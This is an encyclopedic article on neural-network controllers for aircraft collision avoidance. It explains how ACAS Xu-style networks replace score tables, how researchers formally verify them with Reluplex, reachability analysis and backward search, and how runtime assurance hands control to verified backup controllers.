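# Neural-Network Controllers for Multi-Aircraft Collision Avoidance, with Formal Verification and Runtime Fallback

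## Aircraft collision avoidance and neural controllers

An aircraft collision avoidance system is onboard equipment that tracks nearby aircraft, predicts whether any will come dangerously close, and issues a manoeuvre to prevent it. It is the last of three layers of protection. The first is airspace design and flight planning, which, for instance, puts eastbound flights at odd altitudes and westbound flights at even ones. The second is air traffic controllers, or pilots looking out of the window. The onboard system acts mostly in the final minute before a possible collision. In the past decade, engineers have found that small neural networks can represent the decision logic of such a system. These networks are usually right, but no finite number of simulations can show that they never command a turn into the other aircraft, and research groups disagree about how to rule this out.

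The ownship is the aircraft under control, and the intruder is the aircraft it has to avoid. The standard measure of failure is the near mid-air collision (NMAC), which Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) define in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They cite an estimate that fewer than one in ten NMACs would be an actual collision, but counting NMACs lets a simulator treat each aircraft as a point. Collision avoidance systems issue traffic alerts, which only draw the pilot's attention to another aircraft, and resolution advisories (advisories for short), which are commands such as "descend at 1,500 feet per minute" or "strong left". In the newer systems, "clear of conflict", meaning that no manoeuvre is necessary, also counts as an advisory.

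### From written rules to a table of scores

TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System that regulators require on large passenger aircraft, follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. It projects both flight paths forward at constant velocity and issues a warning if the time to closest approach and the projected miss distance fall below set thresholds. To choose an advisory, it projects a standard climb and a standard descent, each with a five-second delay for the pilot's reaction, and picks the direction that leaves more vertical separation. It then projects the individual advisories in that direction and selects the weakest one that still gives enough separation.

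In simulation studies cited by Katz and colleagues, TCAS reduces collision risk by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft carries it and about 62 when both carry it and both crews comply. It can fail when people behave differently from its projection. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction that contradicted their TCAS advisory. TCAS also produces many nuisance alerts in dense traffic, and engineers struggle to fix this because changing one rule can affect the collision risk and the alert rate in ways that are hard to predict.

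The ACAS X family (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X), which the US Federal Aviation Administration began to support in the early 2010s, replaces the rules of TCAS II with a table of scores. The table has a score for each advisory in each situation, and the system issues the advisory with the best score. ACAS Xa gives vertical advisories and is the designated successor to TCAS II on airliners. ACAS Xu is the version for uncrewed aircraft. Many uncrewed aircraft climb and descend more slowly than airliners, so ACAS Xu can also command turns. Neural-network research has concentrated on these horizontal advisories.

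The scores come from a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of decisions taken one after another under uncertainty. It has four parts. The states describe the encounter. The actions are the advisories. A transition model gives the probability of each next state, with random accelerations for the intruder and a random delay for the pilot. A reward function attaches a large penalty to a collision and smaller ones to issuing an advisory, strengthening it or reversing it. Engineers then solve the model by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the moment of collision. The scores there are easy to fill in. One step earlier, the score of an advisory is its immediate reward plus the average value of the states it may lead to, assuming the best choice from then on. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*,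 write the update as

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where Q(s,a) is the score of advisory a in state s, R is the reward, T is the probability of moving to state s′, and γ is a discount factor that makes the calculation converge. Repeating the update over all states fills the table.

Sensors never measure the exact state in flight, so ACAS X uses a set of weighted estimates of the intruder's position, averages the table's scores over them, and picks the advisory with the best average.

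A table made this way is optimal for its model and penalties, but that does not guarantee safety. Katz and colleagues show a simplified example in which a collision is imminent and neither climbing nor descending would help any more, so the best-scoring choice is to issue no advisory and avoid the penalty for issuing one. Even a network that reproduced its table perfectly would therefore be unsafe in any encounter where the table is.

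### Why neural networks came in

The horizontal ACAS Xu table has seven dimensions:

- the distance to the intruder (ρ)
- the angle to the intruder, measured from the ownship's heading (θ)
- the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's (ψ)
- the ownship's speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (τ)
- the previous advisory

A single countdown, τ, represents the whole vertical side of the encounter, which keeps the table from growing further. Even so, the raw output of dynamic programming takes hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers reduced it by a factor of 180, leaving 120 million states with five scores each, or 600 million numbers that take over 2 gigabytes.

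Certified avionics cannot hold that much data, though any laptop can, and certifying new aircraft computers is slow and expensive. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) set a target of under 120 megabytes for existing hardware. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), the latest variants of one common flight management computer still have only 512 megabytes of memory, while embedding the table-based system requires at least 4 gibibytes.

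In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Lopez and colleagues had already tried two ways to reduce the storage needed. One used the table's symmetries to make it smaller. The other trained a neural network to compute the five scores from the seven quantities, so that the aircraft needs to store only the network's parameters. They noted that certification would be a significant concern. The 2018 study developed the neural network approach. Its first network replaced 600 million table entries with about 600,000 parameters, which occupied 2.4 megabytes, roughly a thousandth of the table's size.

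The best and second-best advisories often have nearly equal scores, so a small error in the network's estimates can put the wrong one on top. An ordinary error measure treats overestimates and underestimates alike. Julian and colleagues instead trained the network with an asymmetric measure that penalises it more heavily for underestimating the best advisory's score or overestimating another's. This raised the share of the table's turn advisories that the network reproduced from 72–74 percent to 90–94 percent. Across all states, including the many where no turn is necessary, the network disagreed with the table in about 2 percent. Decision trees, the best conventional alternative they found, disagreed in over 6 percent and took up to 100 megabytes.

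One large network was about 50 times slower than a table lookup, though, and the system may have to handle 30 intruders within the one second between advisories. Julian and colleagues therefore split the job among 45 small networks, one for each combination of τ and previous advisory. This restored the speed, but safety at first got worse. Over 10 million simulated encounters, the NMAC probability was 1.85 in 10,000, against 1.47 for the table. Two changes to the training data lowered it to 1.45, with slightly more reversals of direction than the table produced. Julian and colleagues conclude that the networks outperformed the table, and their explanation is plausible: the networks' output varies smoothly between grid points, while the table uses the value at the nearest one. But if every encounter carries equal weight, the gap is about 20 NMACs out of some 1,450, so it seems safer to conclude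 that compression did no measurable harm in simulation.

### The public ACAS Xu networks

Most later research uses a set of early-prototype networks from the same line of work. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) tested a new verification algorithm on them, and they have since become a standard benchmark. This set also has 45 networks, each with six hidden layers of 50 neurons (the 2018 study used 45 per layer). Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and replaces it with zero if it is negative. This rule, called the rectified linear unit or ReLU, makes the network piecewise linear, a structure that verification tools can use.

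Two of the seven input quantities, τ and the previous advisory, select which network runs. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, list nine values of τ from 0 to 100 seconds and five possible previous advisories, giving 45 combinations. The selected network receives the other five quantities and outputs five scores: clear of conflict (a turn rate of 0 degrees per second), weak left and weak right (1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and strong right (3 degrees per second). The advisory with the lowest score is chosen. The 2018 study uses the opposite sign convention and chooses the highest, which can confuse comparisons between the two.

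In a hypothetical encounter, two aircraft 12,000 feet apart fly straight at each other at the same altitude, each at 600 feet per second. They will meet in ten seconds.

1. The aircraft have no vertical separation, so τ is 0, and the previous advisory was clear of conflict. These two facts select one of the 45 networks.
2. That network receives a distance of 12,000 feet, an angle of 0 (the intruder is dead ahead), a relative heading of 180 degrees, and the two speeds.
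3. Suppose it outputs 0.9 for clear of conflict, 0.4 for weak left, 0.3 for weak right, 0.2 for strong left and 0.1 for strong right. Strong right has the lowest score and becomes the advisory.
4. The ownship turns right at 3 degrees per second. One second later the distance is about 10,800 feet, the intruder sits about 3 degrees to the left of the nose, and the previous advisory is now strong right. A different network therefore makes the next decision.

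If the networks keep outputting a strong right turn, the aircraft pass about 1,550 feet apart. A steady weak turn would leave about 780 feet, not far outside the NMAC limit.

### VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS

Julian and Kochenderfer built two open-source stand-ins for ACAS X to study closed-loop behaviour, because parts of the ACAS X family were still in development and closed to the public. VerticalCAS, based on early versions of ACAS Xa, commands climbs and descents, and HorizontalCAS, based on early versions of ACAS Xu, commands turns. Both use a Markov decision process, a score table, and networks that approximate the table, as described above.

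| | ACAS Xu prototype | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisories | 5 (turns) | 5 (turns) | 9 (vertical) |
| Networks | 45 | 40 | 9 |
| Inputs to each network | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Hidden layers | 6 of 50 neurons | 5 of 25 neurons | 5 of 25 neurons |
| Size of the table | over 2 GB | 40.6 MB | 1.22 GB |
| Size of the networks | under 3 MB | 442 KB | 103 KB |

The HorizontalCAS networks give the same advisory as their table 97.9 percent of the time, and the VerticalCAS networks 94.9 percent. Both systems are simplified versions of ACAS X, which matters when interpreting safety results about them. Julian and Kochenderfer fixed both speeds in HorizontalCAS, at 200 feet per second for the ownship and 185 for the intruder, and their VerticalCAS networks cover only intruders in level flight. Christensen and colleagues compared the public versions with the official ACAS X standards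 and estimated that a full-scale ACAS Xu would have about four orders of magnitude more states per network than HorizontalCAS, and ACAS Xa about one and a half orders of magnitude more than VerticalCAS. A method that can analyze the public versions in a few hours may not be usable at all on the full-scale systems.

### Right answers and safe flights

The easiest safety properties to check for these networks are open-loop properties, which require the output of a single run to meet some condition for every input in a given set. For example, Bak and Tran discuss a property that requires a turn whenever the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the ownship. Open-loop properties do not account for how the aircraft move. Closed-loop safety means that no NMAC occurs from any permitted starting position as the network and the aircraft act on each other over time.

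A network can satisfy the open-loop property and still allow an NMAC. In the earlier head-on encounter, a faulty network might command strong left whenever the previous advisory was a right turn and strong right in all other cases. It always commands a turn, so it satisfies the property. But the ownship swings 3 degrees to the right, then back, then right again. After ten seconds it has drifted only about 160 feet sideways, and the two aircraft have an NMAC. Julian and Kochenderfer found a similar problem in VerticalCAS. When they allowed for a pilot who reacts up to three seconds late, their analysis could no longer exclude NMACs, and they traced this to networks that kept reversing their advisories.

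A counterexample is a case that shows a claim is false. For an open-loop property, it is a single input to the network. Katz and colleagues used their Reluplex algorithm to test whether a particular network always outputs either clear of conflict or weak left when vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was weak left. The algorithm found an input for which the network outputs neither. For closed-loop safety, a counterexample is a whole encounter, with a starting position and a sequence of advisories that ends in an NMAC. Bak and Tran found such encounters for the original ACAS Xu networks, even with perfect sensors, immediate compliance with every advisory and an intruder that only flies straight.

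Reachability analysis is the main tool for proving that no such encounter exists. It computes a set that contains every state the system can reach. In Julian and Kochenderfer's version, the analyst divides the space of possible encounters into small cells and uses a verification tool to find which advisories the network can output within each cell. The analysis starts from the cells where an encounter can begin. It moves each one forward by a second under each of those advisories, allowing for the full range of turn rates or accelerations in the aircraft model, and marks every cell that the result touches. It repeats this until it marks an NMAC cell or the set of marked cells stops changing.

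The analysis marks a whole cell as reachable even when only a corner of it is, so the computed set is an over-approximation of the true one. If the set contains no NMAC, the system is safe, provided that real aircraft stay within the model's limits. If it does contain one, the cause may be a dangerous network or merely coarse cells, and only a concrete counterexample can settle which. Bak and Tran search backwards in time from the NMAC states for a path to a legitimate starting position.

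### Which component should carry the proof?

Researchers broadly agree that simulation alone cannot guarantee a network's behaviour in every encounter. They disagree about which part of the aircraft's control system should be proved safe.

The most direct approach is to analyse the network together with a model of the aircraft before flight, and to let it fly only if the analysis finds no route to an NMAC. A second approach leaves the network unproven and relies on a verified backup. In the Simplex architecture, an untrusted advanced controller flies the mission, and a trusted decision module hands over to a verified baseline controller before the situation becomes unrecoverable. The Black-Box Simplex Architecture does not require the backup to be verified. Its decision module checks each plan the backup proposes during flight, and the safety proof depends on those checks. A third approach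 keeps the score table as the standard of correctness and adds a table of corrections, known as a safety net, which the system consults first and which covers every input on which the network is wrong or unverified. The last approach uses no proof and instead measures the remaining risk in very large numbers of simulated encounters, backed by flight tests. This is broadly how regulators came to accept ACAS Xa, the table-based system for airliners.

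## Proving the neural controller safe before flight

A proof completed on the ground covers every state in a region. The network can then fly without a monitor or backup, so nothing overrides it during an encounter, when a sudden change of command may itself be dangerous. The analysis can run for days, whereas a check in flight has to finish within the second between two advisories. If the analysis finds a fault, engineers can retrain the network before anyone depends on it.

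Early proofs covered individual outputs of the network. Later analyses also modeled the motion of the aircraft, and most of them found near mid-air collisions (NMACs) as well as proving guarantees.

### Turning a network into a satisfiability problem

Reluplex verifies a neural network by searching for a counterexample. The analyst specifies a region of inputs and an output that should never occur there, and the algorithm looks for an input in the region that produces that output. If none exists, the network never produces the output anywhere in the region. This is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) problem, which involves determining whether any values satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic constraints together.

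Most of a ReLU network translates directly into linear equations, because each neuron starts from a weighted sum, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, can handle those. The obstacle is the rule that replaces negative sums with zero. Katz and colleagues give every neuron two variables, $v^b$ for the sum that comes in and $v^f$ for the value that goes out, and add the constraint

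$$v^f = \max(0, v^b)$$

Each neuron is either active, with $v^f = v^b$, or inactive, with $v^f = 0$, and the constraint is linear in both cases. A solver that tried every combination of active and inactive neurons would have to check $2^{300}$ cases for 300 neurons, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Katz and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, so every known algorithm can take exponential time on the hardest cases.

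Reluplex delays choosing whether each ReLU neuron is active or inactive. It lets a neuron's input and output variables temporarily violate the ReLU relation and corrects them during the search. In a toy example from the 2017 paper, one input feeds two hidden neurons. The first receives the input, the second receives its negative, and the network's output is the sum of their outputs. The task is to determine whether an input between 0 and 1 can produce an output between 0.5 and 1.

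1. All variables start at 0. The output is too low, so the algorithm raises it to 0.5.
2. The output is a sum, so one of the hidden neurons has to send out 0.5. The algorithm picks the first.
3. That neuron now sends out 0.5 but takes in 0, which breaks the ReLU rule. The algorithm raises its incoming value to 0.5.
4. The incoming value equals the network's input, so the input becomes 0.5 as well. The second neuron takes in −0.5 and sends out 0, as the rule requires.

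Every constraint now holds, so an input of 0.5 is a solution. The algorithm found it without splitting the problem into an active and an inactive case. In the ACAS Xu experiments, it split on a neuron only after repairing that neuron five times. It also tracks the range of values each variable can take. If a neuron's sum is positive everywhere in the region, the neuron must be active and needs no split. On these networks, the algorithm often had to split on only about a tenth of the neurons.

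Reluplex solved all eight simple test queries within the four-hour limit, the slowest in 93 seconds. The commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three, and the four general-purpose SMT solvers each solved at most two.

### What the ACAS Xu properties establish

Katz and colleagues then checked ten properties, some on nearly all of the 45 networks and others on a single one, and most held. Under the first property, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold (low scores are good) when the intruder is distant and much slower than the ownship. Proving this for 41 networks took about 110 hours in total, and the checks on the other four timed out. The check that one network never advises a strong turn when vertical separation is large also timed out.

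A failed property does not always indicate a fault. The second property requires that, in roughly the same distant encounters, clear of conflict never has the worst score of the five advisories. It failed for 35 of the 36 networks tested. Katz and colleagues judged this acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory.

Proving a property does not necessarily establish much about safety, either. The best known of the ten properties requires a turn when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Its formal version covers aircraft 1,500 to 1,800 feet apart, flying at no less than 980 and 960 feet per second. They close at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they come within 500 feet of each other in under a second. A strong turn moves the ownship only about 25 to 30 feet sideways in that second. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, an NMAC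 occurs regardless of the network's output. Another property requires the network to advise "strong right" when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. It covers distances from 250 to 400 feet at equal altitude, which are already inside the NMAC limit. Julian and Kochenderfer call such properties sanity checks, which seems right.

Rounding error could also make a proof wrong. Exact arithmetic would be too slow for the millions of steps a query can need, so Reluplex uses floating-point numbers and monitors the accumulated rounding error. Katz and colleagues say that this monitoring increases confidence but does not guarantee a correct answer. Bak and Tran report that later verifiers can have the same weakness.

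### Regions in which an advisory is safe

An open-loop check means more if the property it checks comes from the physics of the encounter. In 2017 Jeannin and colleagues derived, for each vertical advisory of ACAS X, the intruder positions that do not lead to an NMAC, and formally proved the result. They designed the analysis for the score table rather than a network, and they found the original ACAS X proposal unsafe.

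Their starting point is the path of an ownship that does exactly what the advisory asks. It accelerates vertically at a constant rate until it reaches the target climb rate and then holds that rate. After τ seconds its height above the starting altitude is

$$h_n(\tau)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{a_{lo}}{2}\tau^2+v_O\tau & \text{if } 0\le\tau<\dfrac{v_{lo}-v_O}{a_{lo}}\\[2ex] v_{lo}\tau-\dfrac{(v_{lo}-v_O)^2}{2a_{lo}} & \text{afterwards}\end{cases}$$

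where $v_O$ is the ownship's climb rate at the start, $v_{lo}$ the target rate and $a_{lo}$ the acceleration. Suppose the ownship flies level and receives the advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. At a quarter of the acceleration of gravity it reaches that rate in about three seconds, and after ten seconds it has gained about 210 feet. If the aircraft lose horizontal separation at that moment, a level-flying intruder up to about 110 feet above the ownship's starting altitude is still safe, because the ownship passes over it with 100 feet to spare.

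This definition of safe assumes that the ownship follows one advisory for the whole encounter. ACAS X can change its advisory every second, so Jeannin and colleagues add a weaker notion. An advisory is "safeable" if the ownship can follow it until the next decision and then still avoid the intruder with the strongest reversal or strengthening available. If the intruder starts in the safeable region and the system always issues a safeable advisory when one exists, an NMAC will never occur, because each decision leaves another safeable advisory available.

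*Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019) tested whether nine neural networks meet this standard. The networks came from an earlier and larger version of VerticalCAS, and each had six hidden layers of 45 neurons. Reluplex accepts only straight boundaries and the regions have curved ones, so the researchers replaced the curves with line segments that slightly enlarge the unsafe side. They then cut the regions into thin slices and checked each slice for states where the network issues an unsafeable advisory even though a safeable one exists.

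The 42,032 queries took 11 hours on nine parallel threads, and 3,957 of them, about 9.4 percent, returned a counterexample. Roughly two thirds of these were clear-of-conflict advisories in situations that required a manoeuvre. The line segments do not seem to have caused the counterexamples. In a further test, Julian and colleagues varied the segments' length from an eighth of a second to two seconds and approximated the curves from either side, and each variant gave the same 1,476 counterexamples.

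Some of the counterexamples are real errors, such as giving no alert when a collision is imminent. Many others lie on the border between "climb" and "descend", where the region unsafe for climbing and the region unsafe for descending meet at a single point. To pass the test, the network would have to switch advisories at exactly that point, which no approximation can do. Julian and colleagues think this requirement is too strict and suggest checking only the states in which at least two advisories are safeable, which would leave the network a little room to switch.

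### A single check that covers unlimited time

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, turned this kind of check into a full closed-loop proof. Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for systems in which a controller acts at intervals and differential equations describe the motion in between. A safety claim has the form

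$$\phi \rightarrow [(\alpha_{\text{ctrl}};\ \alpha_{\text{plant}})^*]\,\psi$$

The formula means that if the encounter starts in a state that satisfies φ, then ψ (here, no NMAC) holds after any number of rounds, each consisting of a control decision and the flight that follows it. The star stands for "any number of rounds", so the claim has no time limit. Proving it requires a loop invariant, a condition that holds at the start, still holds after every round and rules out an NMAC.

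The controller in this formula is an envelope, meaning a rule that says which advisories are acceptable in each state without choosing among them. Jeannin and colleagues had already proved such an envelope and its invariant for ACAS X. What remains is to show that the network's choice always lies within the envelope. If $\zeta_s$ stands for the invariant and $\zeta_c$ for "this advisory is in the envelope", a verifier has to establish that no input satisfies

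$$\zeta_s \wedge \neg\zeta_c$$

This question is about one run of the network, so an open-loop tool can answer it. If no such input exists, the envelope's guarantee also applies to the network, for flights of any length. Open-loop properties can therefore establish closed-loop safety, provided someone first proves that the property is sufficient.

The conditions contain curved boundaries and many nested alternatives, which existing verifiers do not accept. Spelling out the alternatives naively could produce up to 39 trillion queries for the collision avoidance networks. Teuber and colleagues reduce this to about 19,000 by grouping the cases that share an input region. Their tool approximates the curves with straight pieces, runs an off-the-shelf verifier on the approximation, and then tests each candidate counterexample against the exact curve. The exact test stays small because a ReLU network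 is a single linear function on the region around any one counterexample.

They applied the method to eight vertical networks of 270 neurons each, one for every previous advisory except "clear of conflict", with the intruder in level flight. The networks for "do not climb" and "do not descend" each passed in about twenty minutes. The "do not climb" network needed the exact test because the straight-line approximation alone had given false alarms.

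The other six failed, each with between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of counterexamples. In one encounter, the previous advisory was to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The network then switched to a descent of at least 1,500 feet per minute, and an avoidable NMAC followed six seconds later. When the researchers let the intruder climb or descend, they found counterexamples for the two successful networks too.

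The two positive results don't cover clear-of-conflict advisories. Teuber and colleagues, like Jeannin and colleagues, leave these out of the analysis, so "safe" means that none of the other advisories leads to an NMAC. The exception is large, because clear of conflict accounted for most of the counterexamples in the 2019 check, which used networks of the same size.

A failed check shows that the network would make a dangerous choice in some state, but an encounter that starts at long range may never reach that state. The method checks every state inside the invariant, including any that the network's own earlier advisories would never lead to.

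### Following the reachable states forward

Forward reachability starts with the aircraft far apart and computes which states they can reach under the network's advisories. Julian and Kochenderfer applied it to the smaller VerticalCAS networks. They divided the encounter states into 653,600 cells, with the smallest cells where the aircraft are close in altitude. Finding the possible advisories in every cell took about 5.5 hours of processor time.

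The result depends on how the pilot flies. Julian and Kochenderfer first assumed that the ownship accelerates at exactly the average rate for each advisory, except under "clear of conflict", when it accelerates at no more than 3 feet per second squared in either direction. They then widened these limits until the proof failed.

| Widening of the acceleration limits (ft/s²) | Smallest vertical separation when horizontal separation is lost (ft) | Proved safe |
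|---|---|---|
| 0 | 390 | yes |
| 2 | 215 | yes |
| 4 | 113 | yes |
| 5 | 101 | yes |
| 6 | 12 | no |

With an acceleration limit of 5 feet per second squared, the proof clears the 100-foot limit by one foot. For the climb and descent advisories, it covers every acceleration for which the designers built the score table. Under clear of conflict, it allows only 8 feet per second squared, while the table's design model allows 10.7. The proof's failure at 6 feet per second squared may only reflect the coarse cells.

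With the strictest limits, the set of reachable states stops changing 29 seconds after the aircraft lose horizontal separation, so this guarantee also has no time limit. With a three-second pilot delay, the networks kept reversing their advisories, and the analysis could not rule out NMACs until Julian and Kochenderfer added a rule that prevents a second reversal.

HorizontalCAS was harder to verify. The analysis needed 74.1 million cells and 227 hours of processor time, and the researchers had to give the networks the intruder's position in rectangular coordinates because polar ones made the computed sets too loose. If the ownship turns at exactly the specified rates and the intruder does not turn, the aircraft stay at least 1,046 feet apart. Slightly wider turn-rate limits broke the proof. Julian and Kochenderfer then lowered the penalty for alerts in the score table and retrained the networks,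 which then alerted earlier and more often. The new networks tolerated 0.2 degrees per second of extra turn. The designers' model lets the intruder turn at up to 1 degree per second, so the proof covers only a fifth of the turning that the table is meant to handle.

The method could not prove safety in two further cases. In the first, both aircraft had the same speed. Julian and Kochenderfer attribute this failure partly to the over-approximation, but an intruder that can manoeuvre as freely as the ownship can also chase it. In the second, the position error was up to 5 percent of the distance. With this error, many cells allowed both "strong left" and "strong right", and the analysis could not rule out an endless series of reversals. The error also made the computation take about a hundred times longer.

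The same study found that much of the state space does not matter for safety. The researchers varied the distance at which an intruder first appeared, measured by how long the ownship could fly straight ahead while staying 2,000 feet clear of it. HorizontalCAS still avoided every NMAC when this time was 24 seconds, but could not be shown to do so at 20 seconds. A verifier could therefore use coarse cells for distant encounters and devote most of its computation to closer ones.

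Genin and colleagues, at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), also reduce the work by checking only the critical states. Teuber and colleagues describe their method as tailored to ACAS X and limited to simplified control outputs.

### Searching backwards from the collision

Bak and Tran checked the original ACAS Xu prototype networks over their full range of speeds, 100 to 1,200 feet per second for the ownship and 0 to 1,200 for the intruder. Their method works backwards. It rounds the state of the encounter to a grid before passing it to the network, which leaves only finitely many inputs, and then runs the network on them instead of analysing its internals.

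1. **Partition the unsafe states.** Only relative positions matter, so the analysis places the intruder at the origin, flying east, at the moment of the NMAC. The ownship is somewhere within 500 feet. With steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, there are 4 boxes for position, 11 for the ownship's speed, 12 for the intruder's speed and 240 for heading. Each combination occurs with five possible previous advisories, and with the aircraft either at the same altitude or converging vertically. This makes 1,267,200 starting boxes.
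2. **Compute the predecessors.** For each box, the analysis finds all states from which the aircraft could have arrived one second earlier under the given advisory. The turn rate is constant during that second, which makes the equations of motion linear and this step exact.
3. **Run the networks.** The advisory must have come from one of the networks, and which one depends on the advisory before it. The method runs each of the five candidates on every rounded state among the predecessors and keeps the states in which the network really issues the required advisory.
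4. **Repeat or stop.** If a remaining state has the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's range, it is a legitimate start and the path from there ends in an NMAC. If no states remain, the box is safe. Otherwise the search goes back another second.
5. **Refine.** When the search finds an unsafe path, Bak and Tran replay it on the original network without rounding. If the NMAC disappears, they halve one of the grid steps and start again.

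Bak and Tran prove that if every box is found safe, the rounded system is safe, and that continued refinement must eventually produce either such a proof or a real NMAC in the original system. The proof does not apply to the original network, but engineers could install the rounding step on the aircraft so that the system they fly is the one they verified. They suggest that this could appeal to certifiers because the result behaves like a large lookup table. The rounding usually reduces performance slightly.

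The analysis makes assumptions that favour the controller. It assumes perfect sensors, instant compliance, an intruder that flies straight, and a constant speed for each aircraft. It also assumes that the ownship flies straight when the advisory is "clear of conflict", although a real pilot would be free to turn.

Even so, the search found NMACs in the original networks, usually in less than a minute. Four of them show different kinds of failure.

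| Ownship speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | Course of the encounter |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | The network commands a turn as soon as the intruder is in range, but the ownship is too slow to escape |
| 114 | 1,100 | The ownship has already cleared the intruder's path, and the network turns it back |
| 964 | 1,198 | The aircraft converge in altitude over 75 seconds while the network keeps advising right turns |
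| 111 | 390 | After more than two minutes, the advisory flips from weak left to strong right shortly before the NMAC |

In the second encounter, the collision avoidance system caused an NMAC that would not have happened without it. Simulation studies usually compare the number of NMACs with and without the system, so a system can do well even if it causes some. The fourth encounter seems to have a mundane cause. When the angle to the intruder passes through 180 degrees, its value jumps to −180, or the reverse, so the network receives a completely different number even though the geometry has hardly changed.

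Bak and Tran also tried to find such cases by simulation. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters at equal altitude and found an average of 17 NMACs per batch. When the aircraft were converging vertically, the average was 0.07, or about one NMAC in every 14 batches. Nearly all the NMACs involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder. In the vertically converging encounters, the fastest ownship with an NMAC flew at 343 feet per second, while the ownship in the case found by the backward search flew at 964 feet per second.

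Since most failures involved a slow ownship, Bak and Tran restricted its speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. They then proved the rounded system safe in 32 minutes, using a finer grid of 3.7 million boxes. The system was still unsafe between 950 and 1,000 feet per second. A speed of 1,000 feet per second is about 680 miles per hour, which is faster than airliners cruise and faster than many uncrewed aircraft will ever fly. Bak and Tran also proved the rounded system safe at the fixed speeds of the HorizontalCAS study, 200 and 185 feet per second. That proof took one minute on a 128-processor server, although the networks are larger than those of HorizontalCAS.

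Both proofs are also limited because the analysis checks for NMACs only once per second. The NMAC zone is 1,000 feet across, and two fast aircraft can close by more than 2,000 feet in a second, so one could cross the zone between checks. Bak and Tran say that standard methods could extend the analysis to continuous time, but with some extra over-approximation.

The results assume noiseless sensors and no pilot delay. This makes the counterexamples more convincing, because neither sensor noise nor a slow pilot can have caused them, but it weakens the proofs, because a real encounter has both.

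### Larger networks and more aircraft

The size of network that can be verified depends on how much of the input space the proof has to cover. According to Teuber and colleagues, some tools can handle networks with hundreds of thousands of neurons, but only for local robustness, which means that small changes to one particular input don't change the output. Each such proof covers a tiny fraction of the input space. For properties of the whole input space, they reported in 2024 that comparable work outside control systems handled about 100 neurons, and their own largest network had 270. The ACAS Xu prototypes have 300 each. Research has meanwhile moved to other types of network. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) builds on *Reluplex*'s encoding to provide a framework for the convolutional networks common in image processing. Collision avoidance networks are small by comparison, but they are difficult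 to verify because of the range of encounters they have to cover.

The forward analysis of HorizontalCAS took 227 processor hours. Christensen and colleagues estimated that a full-scale system would have ten thousand times as many states. If computing time grew in proportion, the analysis would take more than 2 million processor hours, or about three months on a cluster of a thousand processors. That is a lot of computing but conceivable for a system that thousands of aircraft would carry, though engineers would have to repeat at least part of it after every retraining.

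Verification is harder with more aircraft. Every closed-loop result described above involves one ownship and one intruder, and the intruder does not run its own collision avoidance system. With several intruders, systems like ACAS X choose the best overall response using the scores for all the advisories, not just the best advisory for each intruder. The ownship may then follow an advisory that is only second best for one intruder, and a proof about the network's best advisory does not cover that case.

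A second intruder also multiplies the search space. On Bak and Tran's coarsest grid, it could be in any of about 46,000 squares within range, with 240 headings and 12 speed bands, which gives some 130 million combinations. Pairing these with the 1.27 million starting boxes would make about 170 trillion cases. A verifier could probably prune much of that, since most distant intruders don't affect the outcome, but a third and a fourth intruder would each multiply the number again.

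## Switching to a verified backup controller

In runtime assurance, a monitor checks the system during operation and switches control from the network to a backup controller before the situation becomes unsafe. The proof has to cover only the monitor and the backup, so engineers do not have to repeat it when they retrain the network.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) argues that this proof is usually the easier one. The monitor treats the main controller as a black box, so making that controller more complex does not make the proof harder, and updating it does not invalidate the proof. The backup also has less to do, because it only has to keep the aircraft safe, not reach a destination or save fuel. The paper adds that runtime assurance should increase confidence in a system, but that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller.

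The idea of switching to a verified backup is older than neural controllers. Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, calls it "using simplicity to control complexity" and illustrates it with two sorting programs, a slow one with a correctness proof and a fast one without. The system runs the fast program first, lets it rearrange the items but not alter them, and checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the items instead, so the output is always correct, however bad the fast program is.

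A flight command is harder to check than a sorted list because often nobody can tell whether the command is right. Sha proposes checking its consequences instead. The system may carry out a doubtful command if the backup controller could still handle the resulting state. He cites the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a simpler secondary one based on the control laws of the 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

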